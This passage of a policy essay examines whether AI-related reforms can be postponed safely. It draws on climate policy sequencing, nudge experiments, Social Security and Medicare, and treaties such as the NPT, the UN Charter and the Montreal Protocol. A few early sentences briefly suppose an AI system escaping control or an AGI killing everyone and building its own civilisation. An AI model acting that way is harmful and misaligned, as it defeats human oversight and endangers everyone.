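Slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would give workers more time to organise, but it would help much less against a small group trying to seize power. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that an attacker can do harm without first going through slow organisational adoption. The same is true of a company that uses AGI first inside its own laboratory, or a president who gives it to the security services first. Lock-in would also take time, since a robot police force would take years to build, but the constraints on it may differ from those that slow down an insurance company.

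Kapoor and Narayanan also think that rivals can match the most capable models within months, which would make it hard for one country or company to dominate for long. MacAskill expects the opposite if AI starts to improve itself at an accelerating rate, because even a small lead could then become decisive. Who is right probably affects h more than the exact date of AGI does.

A more general doubt is that early choices rarely last. Empires fall, religions split, and constitutions change in ways their drafters would not have expected. MacAskill answers that past change does not guarantee future change, just as a roulette ball moves unpredictably until it settles in one slot. The main causes of past change were death, new technology, rebellion and foreign rivals, and AGI could weaken each of these.

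That answer shows that permanent institutions are possible, but not that anyone will manage to build them. An AGI with fixed goals would still learn about the world, and what it learned could change how it understood those goals. Rulers who planned to last a million years would have to avoid every serious mistake. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in “most important century”* calls the blog's earlier case for lock-in "pretty hand-wavy", though its author, who thinks this may be the most important century in history, still finds lock-in plausible.

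MacAskill's estimates weaken the argument, which some people make, that preventing extinction should come first because nothing else is likely to have lasting effects. If humans died out, he thinks it more likely than not that another species would eventually build a civilisation on Earth, and he gives roughly even odds that aliens would otherwise settle this part of the universe. That leaves perhaps one chance in four that nobody would. An AGI that killed everyone would probably build its own civilisation. So anyone who wants to prevent these outcomes for the sake of the distant future has to believe that a human civilisation would be better than its replacement, and therefore that a civilisation's character can last. It is hard to believe that and also deny that its injustices can last. Someone who wants to prevent extinction because it would kill eight billion people doesn't have to believe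 that a civilisation's character can last, but also has no reason to assume that unfair institutions will fade within those people's lifetimes.

An eighty-year lock-in is effectively permanent for the people who were asked to wait for reform, because most of them will die before it ends. Many ordinary institutions have lasted that long without AI.

### Keeping reform possible

Kapoor and Narayanan worry that emergency powers over AI would become permanent. If a government tried to keep dangerous models out of everyone's hands, it would have to control more and more research as the technology spread. They would rather governments invest in resilience, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA, tracking dangerous materials and improving cyber defences in hospitals and power grids. In the break-even model, measures like these could bring J close to F, because they protect people without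 concentrating power and can go ahead alongside other reforms. If J equalled F, postponing justice would gain nothing. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the American government has been bad at this kind of patient work, and resilience may not be enough against an AI system that escapes control.

Emergency controls are sometimes lifted and sometimes last. The United States restricted the export of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Courts and later administrations removed most of the restrictions. But the surveillance powers that the FBI gained after a wave of dynamite attacks kept growing. The encryption rules had powerful opponents, which soon included businesses that wanted to sell things online. Workers who lose their jobs to AGI may not find such powerful allies.

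This evidence does not support a single figure for h. The danger is probably low now and would rise after AGI, faster if one group controlled it than if several did. A plan that leaves every reform until AGI is safely in place would therefore begin those reforms just as the danger was rising. Limits on who may control AGI are especially risky to postpone, because they help determine whether anyone can ask for a share of the profits later.

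Governments can also try to lower h directly. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* recommends preventing autocracy after AGI and delaying events that could force civilisation onto one path. A modest first step would be to give laws an expiry date. If a frontier safety law lapsed in 2032 unless Congress renewed it, the people who had waited would have a fixed date on which legislators needed their support. Legislators would also need the companies' support then, and the companies could demand weaker safety rules in return.

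## Do partial reforms build support for the next step or use it up?

The law would partly determine how much political strength the AI companies and the people waiting for other reforms had by a renewal vote in 2032. Political scientists call this policy feedback. An adopted policy affects the interests, beliefs and coalitions that determine the next one. The American political scientist E. E. Schattschneider wrote in 1935 that new policies create a new politics.

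When one reform builds support for the next, that support often starts with the people who benefit. They get something they value, notice it, credit the law for it, and organise to defend it and ask for more. Meanwhile, an agency hires staff and learns to do a job that critics had called impossible, and companies find cheaper ways to comply. But a first law can also make a second harder to pass. Voters may think the problem is solved. The regulated companies may end up with fewer competitors and more money for lobbying. If the law works badly, its opponents can cite it as a reason not to try again.

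Suppose Congress makes AI developers report safety incidents, and a federal office hires forty engineers to read the reports. Five years later, a senator who wants to regulate hiring software can point to people in government who know how to inspect a model. But if the office publishes nothing, voters never learn whether it prevented any harm, and its own staff and the companies' compliance lawyers may be the only people who care whether it survives.

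A reform can also gain or lose force without anyone repealing it. In their work on gradual institutional change, the political scientists James Mahoney and Kathleen Thelen distinguish layering from drift. Layering means adding new rules on top of old ones, as Congress did when it let private insurers offer plans within Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans. The private plans were a small part of the programme at first and now cover more than half of the people in it. Drift happens when rules stay the same but their effect changes because circumstances do. Jacob Hacker used the idea to explain how Americans lost social protection in decades when Congress abolished few programmes. The federal minimum wage reached $7.25 an hour in 2009, and inflation cut its value by almost a third over the next fifteen years. Opponents of a higher wage only had to block increases,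 which is much easier than passing a cut.

An AI law could drift quickly, becoming weaker without legislators voting to change it. If developers learned to get the same abilities from a tenth of the computation, dangerous models would fall below the FRONTIER Act's computing threshold.

### Climate policy as a test

Climate policy offers the most direct evidence that first steps can build support for later ones. Economists have long regarded a carbon price, meaning a tax on emissions or a market in emission permits, as the cheapest way to cut emissions. But a carbon price also raises bills, so governments have usually started with subsidies and technical standards. In *Policy sequencing toward decarbonization*, Meckling, Sterner and Wagner argue that this order helped California and the European Union politically, because the early policies made clean technology cheaper and created businesses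 with an interest in further cuts. In an earlier paper, Meckling and other colleagues counted 54 jurisdictions that had a carbon price before 2013. According to Grist's *Want a global carbon price?*, nearly two-thirds of them had first adopted either a quota for renewable electricity or a guaranteed price for it.

In *What Stands in the Way Becomes the Way* (2017), Pahle, Burtraw and colleagues explain how one policy might make another easier to adopt. They list four barriers to strict climate policy: high costs, opposition from groups that would lose, weak institutions, and other jurisdictions that do nothing. An early policy helps if it lowers one of these barriers without raising the others.

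Germany's guaranteed prices for renewable electricity lowered the first two. In 2000, solar power needed support of about €500 per megawatt-hour. By 2017, large solar installations cost around €70. (Pahle and colleagues give €7, apparently a mistake for 7 cents per kilowatt-hour.) The law also directed benefits to new manufacturers and investors outside the big electricity companies, which had been reluctant to change. These newcomers became a strong lobby for the policy, and Germany raised its target for renewable electricity from 20% by 2020 to at least 80% by 2050. In California, green businesses helped defend the state's climate legislation against a ballot initiative in 2010.

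The German policy nearly became too expensive to keep. Between 2012 and 2013 the surcharge on electricity bills rose from €35.90 to €52.70 per megawatt-hour, and after a public outcry the government redesigned the scheme. It had also exempted heavy users of electricity from some or all of the surcharge, and by 2016 these exemptions covered more than 2,100 companies that used about a quarter of the country's power. Such exemptions can win over an industry that would otherwise block the policy, but they also give it a reason to resist later attempts to remove them.

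Governments can sometimes withdraw these favours. When the EU created its market in emission permits, it at first gave power companies free permits based on their past emissions. This was a form of grandfathering, which partly or fully exempts what already exists from a new rule. Later the EU made the companies buy permits at auction. Leipprand, Flachsland and Pahle find in *Starting low, reaching high?* that EU climate policies were easier to tighten where governments could control costs, compensate reluctant participants, move decisions to the European level and learn from experience.

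Pahle and colleagues set a demanding standard for claiming that one reform led to another. It requires showing that a barrier existed, how the first policy lowered it, and that a stricter policy followed as a result. German solar power meets much of this standard, though world markets were also driving down the price of panels. But Pahle and colleagues chose Germany and California because both were among the most advanced places in climate policy, so the two cases cannot show how often first steps fail.

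In *Policy Sequencing Towards Carbon Pricing*, Linsenmeier, Mohommad and Schwerhoff (2022) studied the order in which the G20 economies and 18 other large emitters adopted climate policies. They sorted national policies into eight types, including regulations, subsidies, research funding and carbon pricing, and recorded when each country first used each type in six sectors. Fifteen of the countries in their comparison had a national carbon price by the end of 2020. In 12 of those, carbon pricing tended to come last of the eight types, compared with about two expected if the order were random. The average gap between the other policies and the carbon price ranged from about 5 years in the EU countries to 18 in Canada.

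They also counted how many of the 48 possible combinations of policy type and sector each country had used. Countries that adopted a carbon price in a given year had used about 11 more combinations than randomly matched countries that had not adopted one. Countries with more policies also tended to start with a higher carbon price, although that result was less robust.

Linsenmeier and colleagues do not claim that the earlier policies caused the later one. A government that already plans a carbon price may pass subsidies to prepare for it, and the link between the number of policies and carbon pricing weakens once they account for differences such as income and fossil fuel reserves. Five of the fifteen countries got their carbon price from the same EU scheme, so they are hardly independent cases. The comparison also omits Finland, Norway, Sweden, Denmark and Poland because their data were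 incomplete. These countries pioneered carbon pricing and may well have adopted it before some of their other climate policies.

The most important limitation for people who are asked to wait is that the ordering comes only from countries that eventually adopted a carbon price. By the end of 2020, countries without one had used an average of about 24 of the 48 combinations, compared with 29.5 for the adopters at the time they adopted. Many countries had therefore taken a lot of the early steps without adopting a carbon price.

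### New supporters and old incumbents

Helping a new industry does not necessarily weaken the old one. *Modelling the impacts of policy sequencing on energy decarbonization* (Luo, Peng and colleagues, 2026) simulated an American energy policy that began with subsidies and added penalties later. To reach the same long-term emissions cuts, the penalties still had to be about as large as without the subsidies. Peng reports in *What About Emissions?* that if the simulated policy switched to a carbon price within ten years, the price needed in 2050 was 11% higher than under a policy that used a carbon price from the start. It was up to 40% higher after twenty years of subsidies, and 67% higher if the subsidies also stopped and started.

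The model covers technology and costs but not votes, so it can't be used to predict whether the subsidies would win enough support for the carbon price. But its results suggest that a long first stage makes the second one harder. Because the subsidies are added to the fossil fuel economy without replacing it, oil and gas companies keep much of their business and their reasons to oppose a carbon price until a later law forces them to shrink.

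The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022 was an attempt to create supporters. It offered $161 billion in incentives for clean energy, and much of the investment went to Republican and swing states. In 2024 the political scientists Alexander Gazmararian, Nathan Jensen and Dustin Tingley surveyed more than 5,000 Americans to see whether it had worked. DeSmith reports in *For policymakers, standing behind the curtain comes with risks* that people who lived near a new project were more likely to know about it but no more likely to credit President Biden. Among all respondents, 49% thought their governor was at least partly responsible, while 41% gave Biden some credit. Governors and business leaders had talked about the projects steadily, whereas Biden's statements tapered off soon after the law passed. In July 2025 President Trump signed a law that scaled back many of the incentives.

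In counties that qualified for the act's extra tax credits, mostly because they had depended on fossil fuels, support for state renewable energy requirements rose by 5 percentage points relative to comparison counties. Support for regulating carbon emissions and for clean air and water rules did not rise comparably. People wanted more of what was bringing them investment, which is much narrower than wanting the next stage of climate policy. Similarly, a law that paid for AI audits might create a lobby for more audits without building support for workers' rights or public ownership.

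### When a small measure satisfies demand

A first step can also weaken support for the next one before it has had any effect. Three behavioural scientists tested this in six experiments published in 2019. They asked people about a carbon tax, which was $40 a ton in the first experiments, and about a "nudge", a small change in how a choice is presented. The nudge enrolled households in a renewable electricity plan unless they opted out. In some experiments, people considered either the tax alone or both policies together. In others, everyone considered both, but the order varied. Two experiments repeated the test with pensions, using automatic enrolment in a savings plan as the nudge and a larger social security tax as the stronger measure.

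| Participants | Policies | Support for the tax without the nudge | Support when people saw the nudge too, or saw it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 201 | Carbon tax, green nudge | 70% | 55% |
| 800 | The same, with the tax described mildly | 72% | 63% |
| | The same, with the tax's costs stressed | 46% | 38% |
| 802 | Carbon tax, green nudge | 45% | 26% |
| | Carbon tax, retirement savings nudge | 44% | 44% |
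| 1,208 | Carbon tax, green nudge | 61% | 43% |
| | Social security tax, retirement savings nudge | 59% | 41% |
| 641 policy school alumni | Carbon tax, green nudge | 76% | 59% |
| | Social security tax, retirement savings nudge | 64% | 54% |
| 757 | Carbon tax, green nudge | 70% | 60% |

Several of the smaller differences could be due to chance, including both differences in the experiment with 800 people. But together, the environmental experiments show a clear effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, which is fairly small by the usual conventions. The nudge reduced support for the carbon tax even among policy school alumni, more than half of whom had held jobs in which they influenced public policy.

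People supported the carbon tax less when the easier measure seemed to deal with the same problem. The retirement nudge left support for the tax unchanged, so the drop was not just reluctance to approve two policies at once. Many people also overestimated the easier measure, rating it at least as effective as the tax, although the tax would cut emissions much more.

In the last experiment, two messages removed the effect. Support for the tax was 60% among people who saw the nudge first with neither message, 72% among those told that the nudge would reduce emissions only slightly, and 73% among those told that the government could use the tax revenue to lower other taxes. Neither message significantly reduced support for the nudge. Asking about the tax first did not reduce it either, so campaigners who want both might do well to ask for the harder reform first.

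The experiments used hypothetical choices in a questionnaire, so they measure how a proposal affects opinion at the outset. They could not show whether people would demand something stronger if emissions were still rising after five years of the nudge, or whether companies that profited from it would begin to lobby. The climate studies follow what happens over years. Both can be right, because a nudge might reduce support for a tax this year and still help to build an industry of companies that favor one in 2040.

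Companies can also offer the easy measure themselves. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments in which they told voters, environmental activists and government officials about modest voluntary programmes to limit companies' environmental damage. In all three groups, the programmes reduced demand for stricter government rules. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part, which is a reason to look carefully at voluntary commitments that all the leading AI companies sign together.

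It can be reasonable to want less regulation after companies have acted. If they have already prevented half the damage, there is less left for a law to prevent. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a mathematical model of companies, activists and regulators, finds that self-regulation saves administrative costs but also leads to delays. Companies may also abandon the voluntary rules once the pressure for a law has gone.

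### Social Security and Medicare

The history of American social insurance includes both outcomes. The Social Security Act of 1935 created old-age pensions financed by a tax on wages, but it left out farm workers and domestic servants, among others. It did not cover about two-thirds of black workers. Charles Houston of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People compared the bill to a sieve with holes just the right size for most of them to fall through. Historians still disagree about how much of this was due to Southern congressmen who wanted to keep black labour cheap, and how much to Treasury officials who doubted they could collect the tax from millions of farms and households.

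In 1950 Congress extended Social Security to farm and domestic workers with regular jobs, and in 1954 it added many of the rest. The expansion was far from automatic. During the 1940s Congress repeatedly postponed planned increases in the payroll tax, and in 1948 it overrode President Truman's veto to remove several hundred thousand people from the program. Truman's party won back Congress that November, and the expansion followed. It came too late for some people, since a farm worker who was 60 in 1935 was 75 by 1950.

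The programme's design helped it expand, because new members began paying contributions straight away but mostly drew pensions much later. Admitting them improved the scheme's finances for years and cost existing members nothing. The officials who ran it wanted wider coverage almost from the beginning, and after a decade of collecting the tax they could answer earlier doubts about whether it was practical. Changes outside the programme mattered too. The economists Lee Alston and Joseph Ferrie argue that Southern landowners opposed federal welfare because it would make their workers less dependent on them, and that this opposition faded as machines took over the cotton harvest.

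Medicare began in 1965 as health insurance for people aged 65 and over. Robert Ball, then head of the Social Security Administration, later wrote that its designers had chosen older people as a fallback because a plan limited to them could pass. They expected it to lead to insurance for everyone, perhaps with children next. In 1972 Congress added people with long-term disabilities or kidney failure. More than sixty years after the original law, most working-age Americans still cannot join.

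Medicare created a powerful group of supporters, but they mainly wanted to protect Medicare. When Congress debated President Obama's health reform, opponents told older voters that it would take money from their programme, and in polls they were among the groups least favourable to the reform. In December 2009 Senate Democrats dropped a plan to let people buy into Medicare from age 55 because they could not get Senator Joe Lieberman's vote.

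Expansion was also difficult because most workers already had tax-subsidised insurance through their employers, so a universal programme would have replaced something they knew. Private insurers had a large business to defend, and Medicare had relieved them of their most expensive customers. It had also taken the most sympathetic group out of the campaign for universal insurance. The original law paid hospitals and doctors generously to get them to cooperate, and spending rose so fast that any expansion looked very expensive.

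The two cases differed in whether newcomers seemed to strengthen the programme or to compete with its members, and in whether another industry already did business where the programme was supposed to expand. When wider Social Security coverage was recommended in 1948, no insurance company was making much money from the pensions of maids and cotton pickers. The founders' intentions don't explain the difference, since Ball had directed the staff of the advisory council that made that recommendation and hoped for growth in both cases. Two histories can't prove that these features were decisive, but the German case fits, since the renewable energy law created companies that would profit from the next expansion.

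### What carries over to AI

The beneficiaries of an AI safety law would be much harder to organise than pensioners. If no biological attack happens, nobody can tell whether the law prevented one. Americans often failed to credit the federal government even for a solar factory nearby. The Kleinman Center's *Breaking Down or Charging Up* recommends making policies last through clear communication, early benefits for local groups, and help for beneficiaries to organise. A safety law could do a little of this by letting employees see their own company's incident reports, which would give them a benefit to defend.

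The most visible winners might instead be auditors, security firms and the large developers that can best afford to comply. The auditors would probably support stricter testing but have no obvious reason to campaign for a fairer division of the profits. The developers could become the equivalent of the private health insurers. Bostrom's proposed worldwide share ownership would also give many people something to lose from a later move to public ownership, much as workers with good insurance had something to lose from a universal plan.

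Administrative capacity is more likely to carry over. Engineers who can test whether a model helps with biological weapons already know much of what they would need to test a hiring system for discrimination, and a legislature could add that task without setting up a new agency. But the agency might not want it. Social Security's officials believed in wider coverage, while national security specialists might consider workplace complaints a distraction.

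The nudge experiments suggest that the way politicians describe the first law matters too. People who want "something done about AI" may be satisfied by a bill called the Great American AI Act, whatever it leaves out. A bill presented as protection against engineered pandemics is less likely to reduce demand for labour laws, just as the retirement nudge did not affect support for the carbon tax. Senators who want a second stage could say what the first one will not do, but those who want the issue to go away have an incentive to leave that out.

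The timing of past reforms is the hardest part to apply to AI. Farm workers waited at least fifteen years, and countries that adopted carbon pricing did so an average of 5 to 18 years after their other policies. If a second AI reform had the same chance of passing every year, its chance of passing within three years would be 45% if the average wait were 5 years and 15% if it were 18. These estimates are optimistic because they are based on reforms that eventually succeeded. AI politics may move faster, especially after an accident, but elections, court cases and union campaigns still take months or years.

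Meanwhile, the first law would be drifting out of date. Congress prevented this with Social Security by making pensions rise automatically with prices from 1975, but the federal minimum wage rises only when Congress votes to raise it. A frontier safety law could let an agency revise the computing threshold every year without a new vote in Congress. However, an administration that disliked the law could use the same power to raise the threshold until the law covered nobody.

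## What became of promised second stages in treaties

Countries that accept the first stage of a treaty in return for a promised second one usually can't get the second without the consent of countries that already have what they wanted. Congress can pass a second AI law whenever it has the votes, but there is no equivalent legislature for treaties. A treaty on AGI could easily create this situation. Suppose most countries agree not to build AGI and to allow inspections, while the few that have it promise to share the benefits later. The ban would take effect at once, before the further talks needed to arrange the sharing.

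The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, the United Nations Charter, the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer and the World Health Organization's Pandemic Agreement all settled one part first in roughly this way. Under each, some countries had to wait for something they wanted, and their means of getting it differed widely.

### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970 and divides its members into two groups. The United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China had all tested nuclear weapons before 1967, and the treaty lets them keep those weapons for the time being. Every other member promises never to acquire any and accepts inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, these members get access to civilian nuclear technology, and Article VI requires all members to pursue "negotiations in good faith" on ending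 the arms race and on disarmament. Article VI sets no deadline or warhead limit and does not provide for inspections to check compliance.

The two promises are therefore enforced very unequally. If inspectors find undeclared uranium, the agency's board can report the country to the Security Council, where the five nuclear powers have vetoes. A country that thinks the five are not negotiating has almost nowhere to take its complaint. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that states must conclude disarmament talks as well as start them, but its advisory opinions are not binding. In 2014 the Marshall Islands, where the United States had tested 67 nuclear weapons, tried to sue all nine nuclear-armed states, but only the cases against Britain, India and Pakistan went ahead, because only those three had accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction. The court dismissed all three cases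 in 2016 without ruling on disarmament, because it found that no legal dispute had existed when the Marshall Islands filed them. In the British case the judges split 8–8, and the court's president cast the deciding vote.

The countries waiting for nuclear disarmament once had much more leverage. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's first term was 25 years, and in 1995 its members had to decide whether to extend it indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. Another 25-year term would have forced the nuclear powers to ask for renewal in 2020. Instead, the members extended the treaty indefinitely. In exchange they got a stronger review process, a resolution in favour of a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, and a set of principles that called for a ban on nuclear tests by 1996 and early talks on ending the production of material for bombs.

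Most of that came to little. Diplomats finished the test-ban treaty in 1996, but it has never entered into force. The talks on bomb material never properly began, and the Middle Eastern zone does not exist. Still, a fixed term would have been risky for the waiting countries too, because if a later renewal had failed, their neighbours would have been free to build bombs.

The members review the treaty about every five years. The last three reviews, in 2015, 2022 and May 2026, ended without an agreed outcome, and Elbahtimy (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Gridlock*, notes that three in a row had never failed before. These failures don't prove that the nuclear powers have broken their word on disarmament, because the final disagreements were about other things. The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) describes them. In 2015 the United States objected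 to a proposed conference on the Middle Eastern zone. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power station. In 2026 the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never acquire nuclear weapons, and Iran refused to accept it. Only the 2015 dispute was about a postponed promise, since the zone was among the things promised in return for the 1995 extension.

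The changes to the 2026 draft are better evidence about disarmament. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) compares the first version with the fourth. By the fourth, the draft had lost or weakened its language on the urgency of disarmament, its criticism of countries that were modernising or expanding their arsenals, and its call for a new treaty between the United States and Russia. It had also lost the principle that indefinite extension of the treaty does not imply indefinite possession of nuclear weapons, which the countries waiting for disarmament had particular reason to want after 1995. The American delegate said his government had been ready to accept the fourth version.

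Even that version would have reaffirmed the decisions members made by consensus in 1995, 2000 and 2010, according to Kimball's *Cracks in the Foundation of the NPT* (2026). Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) reports that when the conference's president asked for agreement only on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too. The next review is in 2031.

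New START, the last treaty limiting the two largest nuclear arsenals, allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor.

The longer record is much better. The world had about 70,000 nuclear warheads in 1986 and has about 12,000 now. The American and Russian treaties that required some of these cuts mention Article VI in their preambles, so the promise may have had some influence. But much of the fall came as the Cold War was ending, and better relations between Washington and Moscow explain the timing more easily than a duty that had existed since 1970. When relations worsened, the waiting countries could not keep disarmament going.

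The first stage also did much of what it was meant to do. Only four countries outside the original five have nuclear weapons today. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and North Korea joined but announced its withdrawal in 2003. South Africa dismantled its six bombs before joining. *Risky Business*, from NTI, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers, credits the treaty and the institutions around it with preventing a world of 30 or 40 nuclear-armed states. Nobody can know how many states would have built weapons without the treaty, and American security guarantees probably deserve some of the credit. But countries such as Indonesia and Mexico have benefited from having neighbours without bombs, so signing the treaty may well have been worthwhile for them even if the original five never disarm.

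Countries without nuclear weapons may not stay loyal to the Non-Proliferation Treaty for ever. *A Broken Bargain*, by the British nuclear policy think tank BASIC, argues that governments increasingly interpret the treaty's obligations as separate, although they were supposed to reinforce one another. Nothing in the treaty releases a country from its promise not to acquire nuclear weapons if the nuclear powers fail to disarm. It can withdraw with three months' notice, but that is a drastic step for a country whose only complaint is that talks are going slowly.

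### The UN Charter and Article 109

The five countries with special status in the nuclear treaty also have permanent seats on the Security Council and a veto over its decisions. Many smaller countries objected to the veto when they negotiated the UN Charter in San Francisco in 1945. They accepted it partly because Article 109 allowed for a conference to review the Charter.

Campaigners often describe the review conference on the UN Charter as a broken promise. In *Momentum Finally to Change the UN Charter* (2026), an opinion piece for Foreign Policy In Focus, the political scientist Justin Haner says that delegates signed on condition that the conference would take place within ten years. The Charter itself promised only that if no conference had met before the General Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda (Article 109(3), reprinted in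 the General Assembly's *Amendment to Article 109 of the Charter of the United Nations*, 1965). The conference would then meet if a majority of the Assembly and any seven of the Security Council's eleven members voted for it.

So the smaller countries were guaranteed a vote on whether to hold a conference. The terms were fairly generous, since the Assembly needed only a simple majority for that vote instead of the two-thirds required in other years, and no permanent member could veto the decision in any year. But every permanent member would have to ratify any change to the Charter that the conference recommended, so any one of the five could block a proposal to abolish the veto.

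The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* briefed the American delegation for the tenth session, in 1955. It predicted outright opposition only from the Soviet bloc, but it also reported doubts about deciding that year among Commonwealth, Western European, Scandinavian and neutral countries, so the hesitation extended beyond the great powers. The US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission* contains a draft resolution that British diplomats informally showed the Americans, which said that a conference would be desirable "at an appropriate time".

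The Assembly adopted much the same formula on November 21. It decided to hold a review conference at an appropriate time and set up a committee to consider when that might be. *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)* (UN Security Council, 1955) records that the Council agreed on December 16 by nine votes to one, with one abstention. The Soviet Union voted against but could not block the decision. The countries that wanted a review had therefore won the vote that the Charter promised them, but they still had no conference because they had agreed to hold one without setting a date.

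The committee never found an appropriate time for a conference. In 1965 the UN's secretary-general suggested deleting the paragraph about the tenth session as obsolete, then withdrew the suggestion. One delegate thought the paragraph should stay because the 1955 decision had "not yet been fully implemented". Two years later the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967) recommended keeping the committee and again proposed no date. The Soviet delegate said that countries should obey the existing Charter and that nothing justified a review.

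The Assembly put suggestions for a review of the Charter back on its agenda in 1969, at Colombia's request. It created a new committee on the Charter in 1974, widened its task the next year, and has discussed its reports regularly since. By 2009, according to the United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal) — 64th session*, much of the discussion was about sanctions, and several delegations raised the possibility of shortening the committee's meetings.

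UN members have enlarged the Security Council once, and they did it without a review conference. In December 1963 the General Assembly voted to add four elected seats, raising the total from eleven to fifteen. The Soviet Union and France voted against, and the United States and Britain abstained. Yet all five permanent members ratified the change, and it took effect in August 1965. Dozens of newly independent countries had joined the UN by then, and the great powers had reasons not to offend them. The five also gave up very little, because they kept their seats and vetoes.

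Even trivial changes to the Charter are slow. After the Security Council's enlargement, one paragraph of Article 109 still required the votes of seven Council members instead of nine. Changing that one word took two and a half years and the consent of 83 countries, according to the UN General Assembly's record of ratifications.

Talks on a further enlargement continue, and in July 2026 the Assembly carried them over to its next session. India's delegate counted 17 rounds so far with "no liberation in sight" (United Nations, *General Assembly*, 2026). Japan, speaking also for Brazil, Germany and India, said 119 countries favoured adding both permanent and elected seats. That is a majority of the UN's 193 members, but an amendment needs two-thirds, or 129, and then ratification by all five permanent members.

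Interest in Article 109 has revived too. Haner lists several governments that support using it, including Brazil, India and South Africa. In June, the Club de Madrid, a group of former heads of state and government, called for a review conference. The Global Governance Forum's *Article 109, for a renewed UN Charter* sets out a timetable in which the Assembly would vote in 2027 to hold a conference. The conference would begin in 2030, 75 years after the Assembly first decided to hold one.

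### The Montreal Protocol

The Montreal Protocol is the standard example of a modest first step that led to a much larger one. It controls chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which shields people from ultraviolet light. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), once widely used in refrigerators and spray cans. In September 1987 governments agreed to freeze consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and then halve it over roughly ten years. American officials had estimated that just stopping the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine would take a cut of about 85%, so the first step was too small even on the evidence of the time.

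But the negotiators had also settled how members could take the next step. From 1990, expert panels had to assess the science and the available substitutes at least every four years, so that members could decide whether to tighten the limits. For chemicals already on the list, members can use a procedure called adjustment.

1. A member proposes a stricter limit at least six months before a meeting.
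2. The members try to agree by consensus. If they fail, a two-thirds majority is enough, and since the early 1990s it has had to include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the developed ones.
3. The new limit binds every member six months after official notice of the decision, including any that voted against it. No parliament has to ratify it.

Adding a new chemical requires a formal amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. In practice, members have always made adjustments by consensus, though a country that might be outvoted has good reason to compromise.

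The parties to the Montreal Protocol used its procedure for tightening controls at the first opportunity. In London in 1990 they agreed to end consumption of the main CFCs in developed countries by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the date forward to 1996, apart from a few essential uses. By comparison, Article VI of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty still sets no date for disarmament after 56 years.

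Poorer countries had a separate complaint, which was that they had done little to damage the ozone layer and the substitutes were expensive. The 1987 text let developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the chemicals per person delay each limit by ten years. This grace period eased a burden on the poor, unlike the delay in the nuclear treaty, which applied to a duty that fell mainly on the powerful. The ten years were not enough for China and India, which expected to make many more refrigerators and stayed out. If they had produced CFCs freely, they could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

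China and India had bargaining power because they had not joined the treaty. The 1987 text had mentioned assistance only vaguely, but in London richer countries agreed to create a fund to pay the extra costs of switching to safer chemicals, such as converting a refrigerator factory. They offered $160 million for the first three years and a further $80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Developing and developed countries have equal numbers of seats on the committee that runs the fund.

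The London terms also tied the poorer countries' duties to outside help, by stating that their capacity to comply will depend on the finance and technology that richer members provide. If a country cannot meet a limit because that help has not arrived, it can notify the other members, who then cannot begin proceedings against it until they have considered its case. The country can therefore respond without leaving the treaty, an option that members of the nuclear treaty do not have.

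Under the Montreal Protocol, countries have phased out about 99% of the chemicals on the original lists, and scientists expect the ozone layer to recover to its 1980 condition by around 2040 over most of the world and by about 2066 over the Antarctic. Several other factors helped, the most important being that no government's power over its rivals depended on CFCs. A small number of companies made most of the world's CFCs, and DuPont, the largest, announced in 1988 that it would stop. Once companies had invested in substitutes, they had a commercial interest in seeing their competitors' CFCs banned, a helpful form of policy feedback. The protocol also restricted trade in the chemicals with countries that stayed out.

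The adjustment procedure suits some AI rules very well. Members of an AGI treaty could use something similar to lower a computing threshold as models became more efficient, without waiting years for every parliament to approve each change. Governments would be much more reluctant to accept the same procedure for ownership or control of AGI, because a two-thirds vote could then take away the advantage that made them powerful.

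### The WHO Pandemic Agreement

Countries negotiating a pandemic agreement tried a stricter safeguard called linkage, a legal tie that keeps one part of an agreement from taking effect until another is settled. Rich countries want laboratories everywhere to quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, which companies need to develop vaccines, and poorer countries want a share of those vaccines.

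In 2007 Indonesia stopped sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the WHO's laboratory network, because companies were using such samples to make vaccines that Indonesia could not afford. In 2011 the WHO's members agreed on a framework for sharing flu viruses and some of the resulting vaccines and income, but it did not cover other diseases. Rich countries later bought most of the early doses of COVID-19 vaccines.

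The WHO's member states adopted the Pandemic Agreement at the World Health Assembly on May 20, 2025. The agreement (WHO, 2025) covers matters such as prevention, research and supply chains, and it describes the main terms of a system for sharing pathogens and benefits. In a pandemic emergency, each participating manufacturer would make about 20% of its vaccines, treatments and tests available to the WHO as it produced them. It would donate at least half of that, or 10% of production, and offer the rest for sale at affordable prices. But the agreement leaves the details, including which companies count as participating manufacturers, to an annex.

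Under Article 31, no country can sign the agreement until the Assembly has adopted the annex. Sixty countries must then ratify the agreement before it enters into force. Article 12 also requires all elements of the sharing system to start operating simultaneously, so rich countries can't use the system to collect samples first and negotiate about vaccines afterwards.

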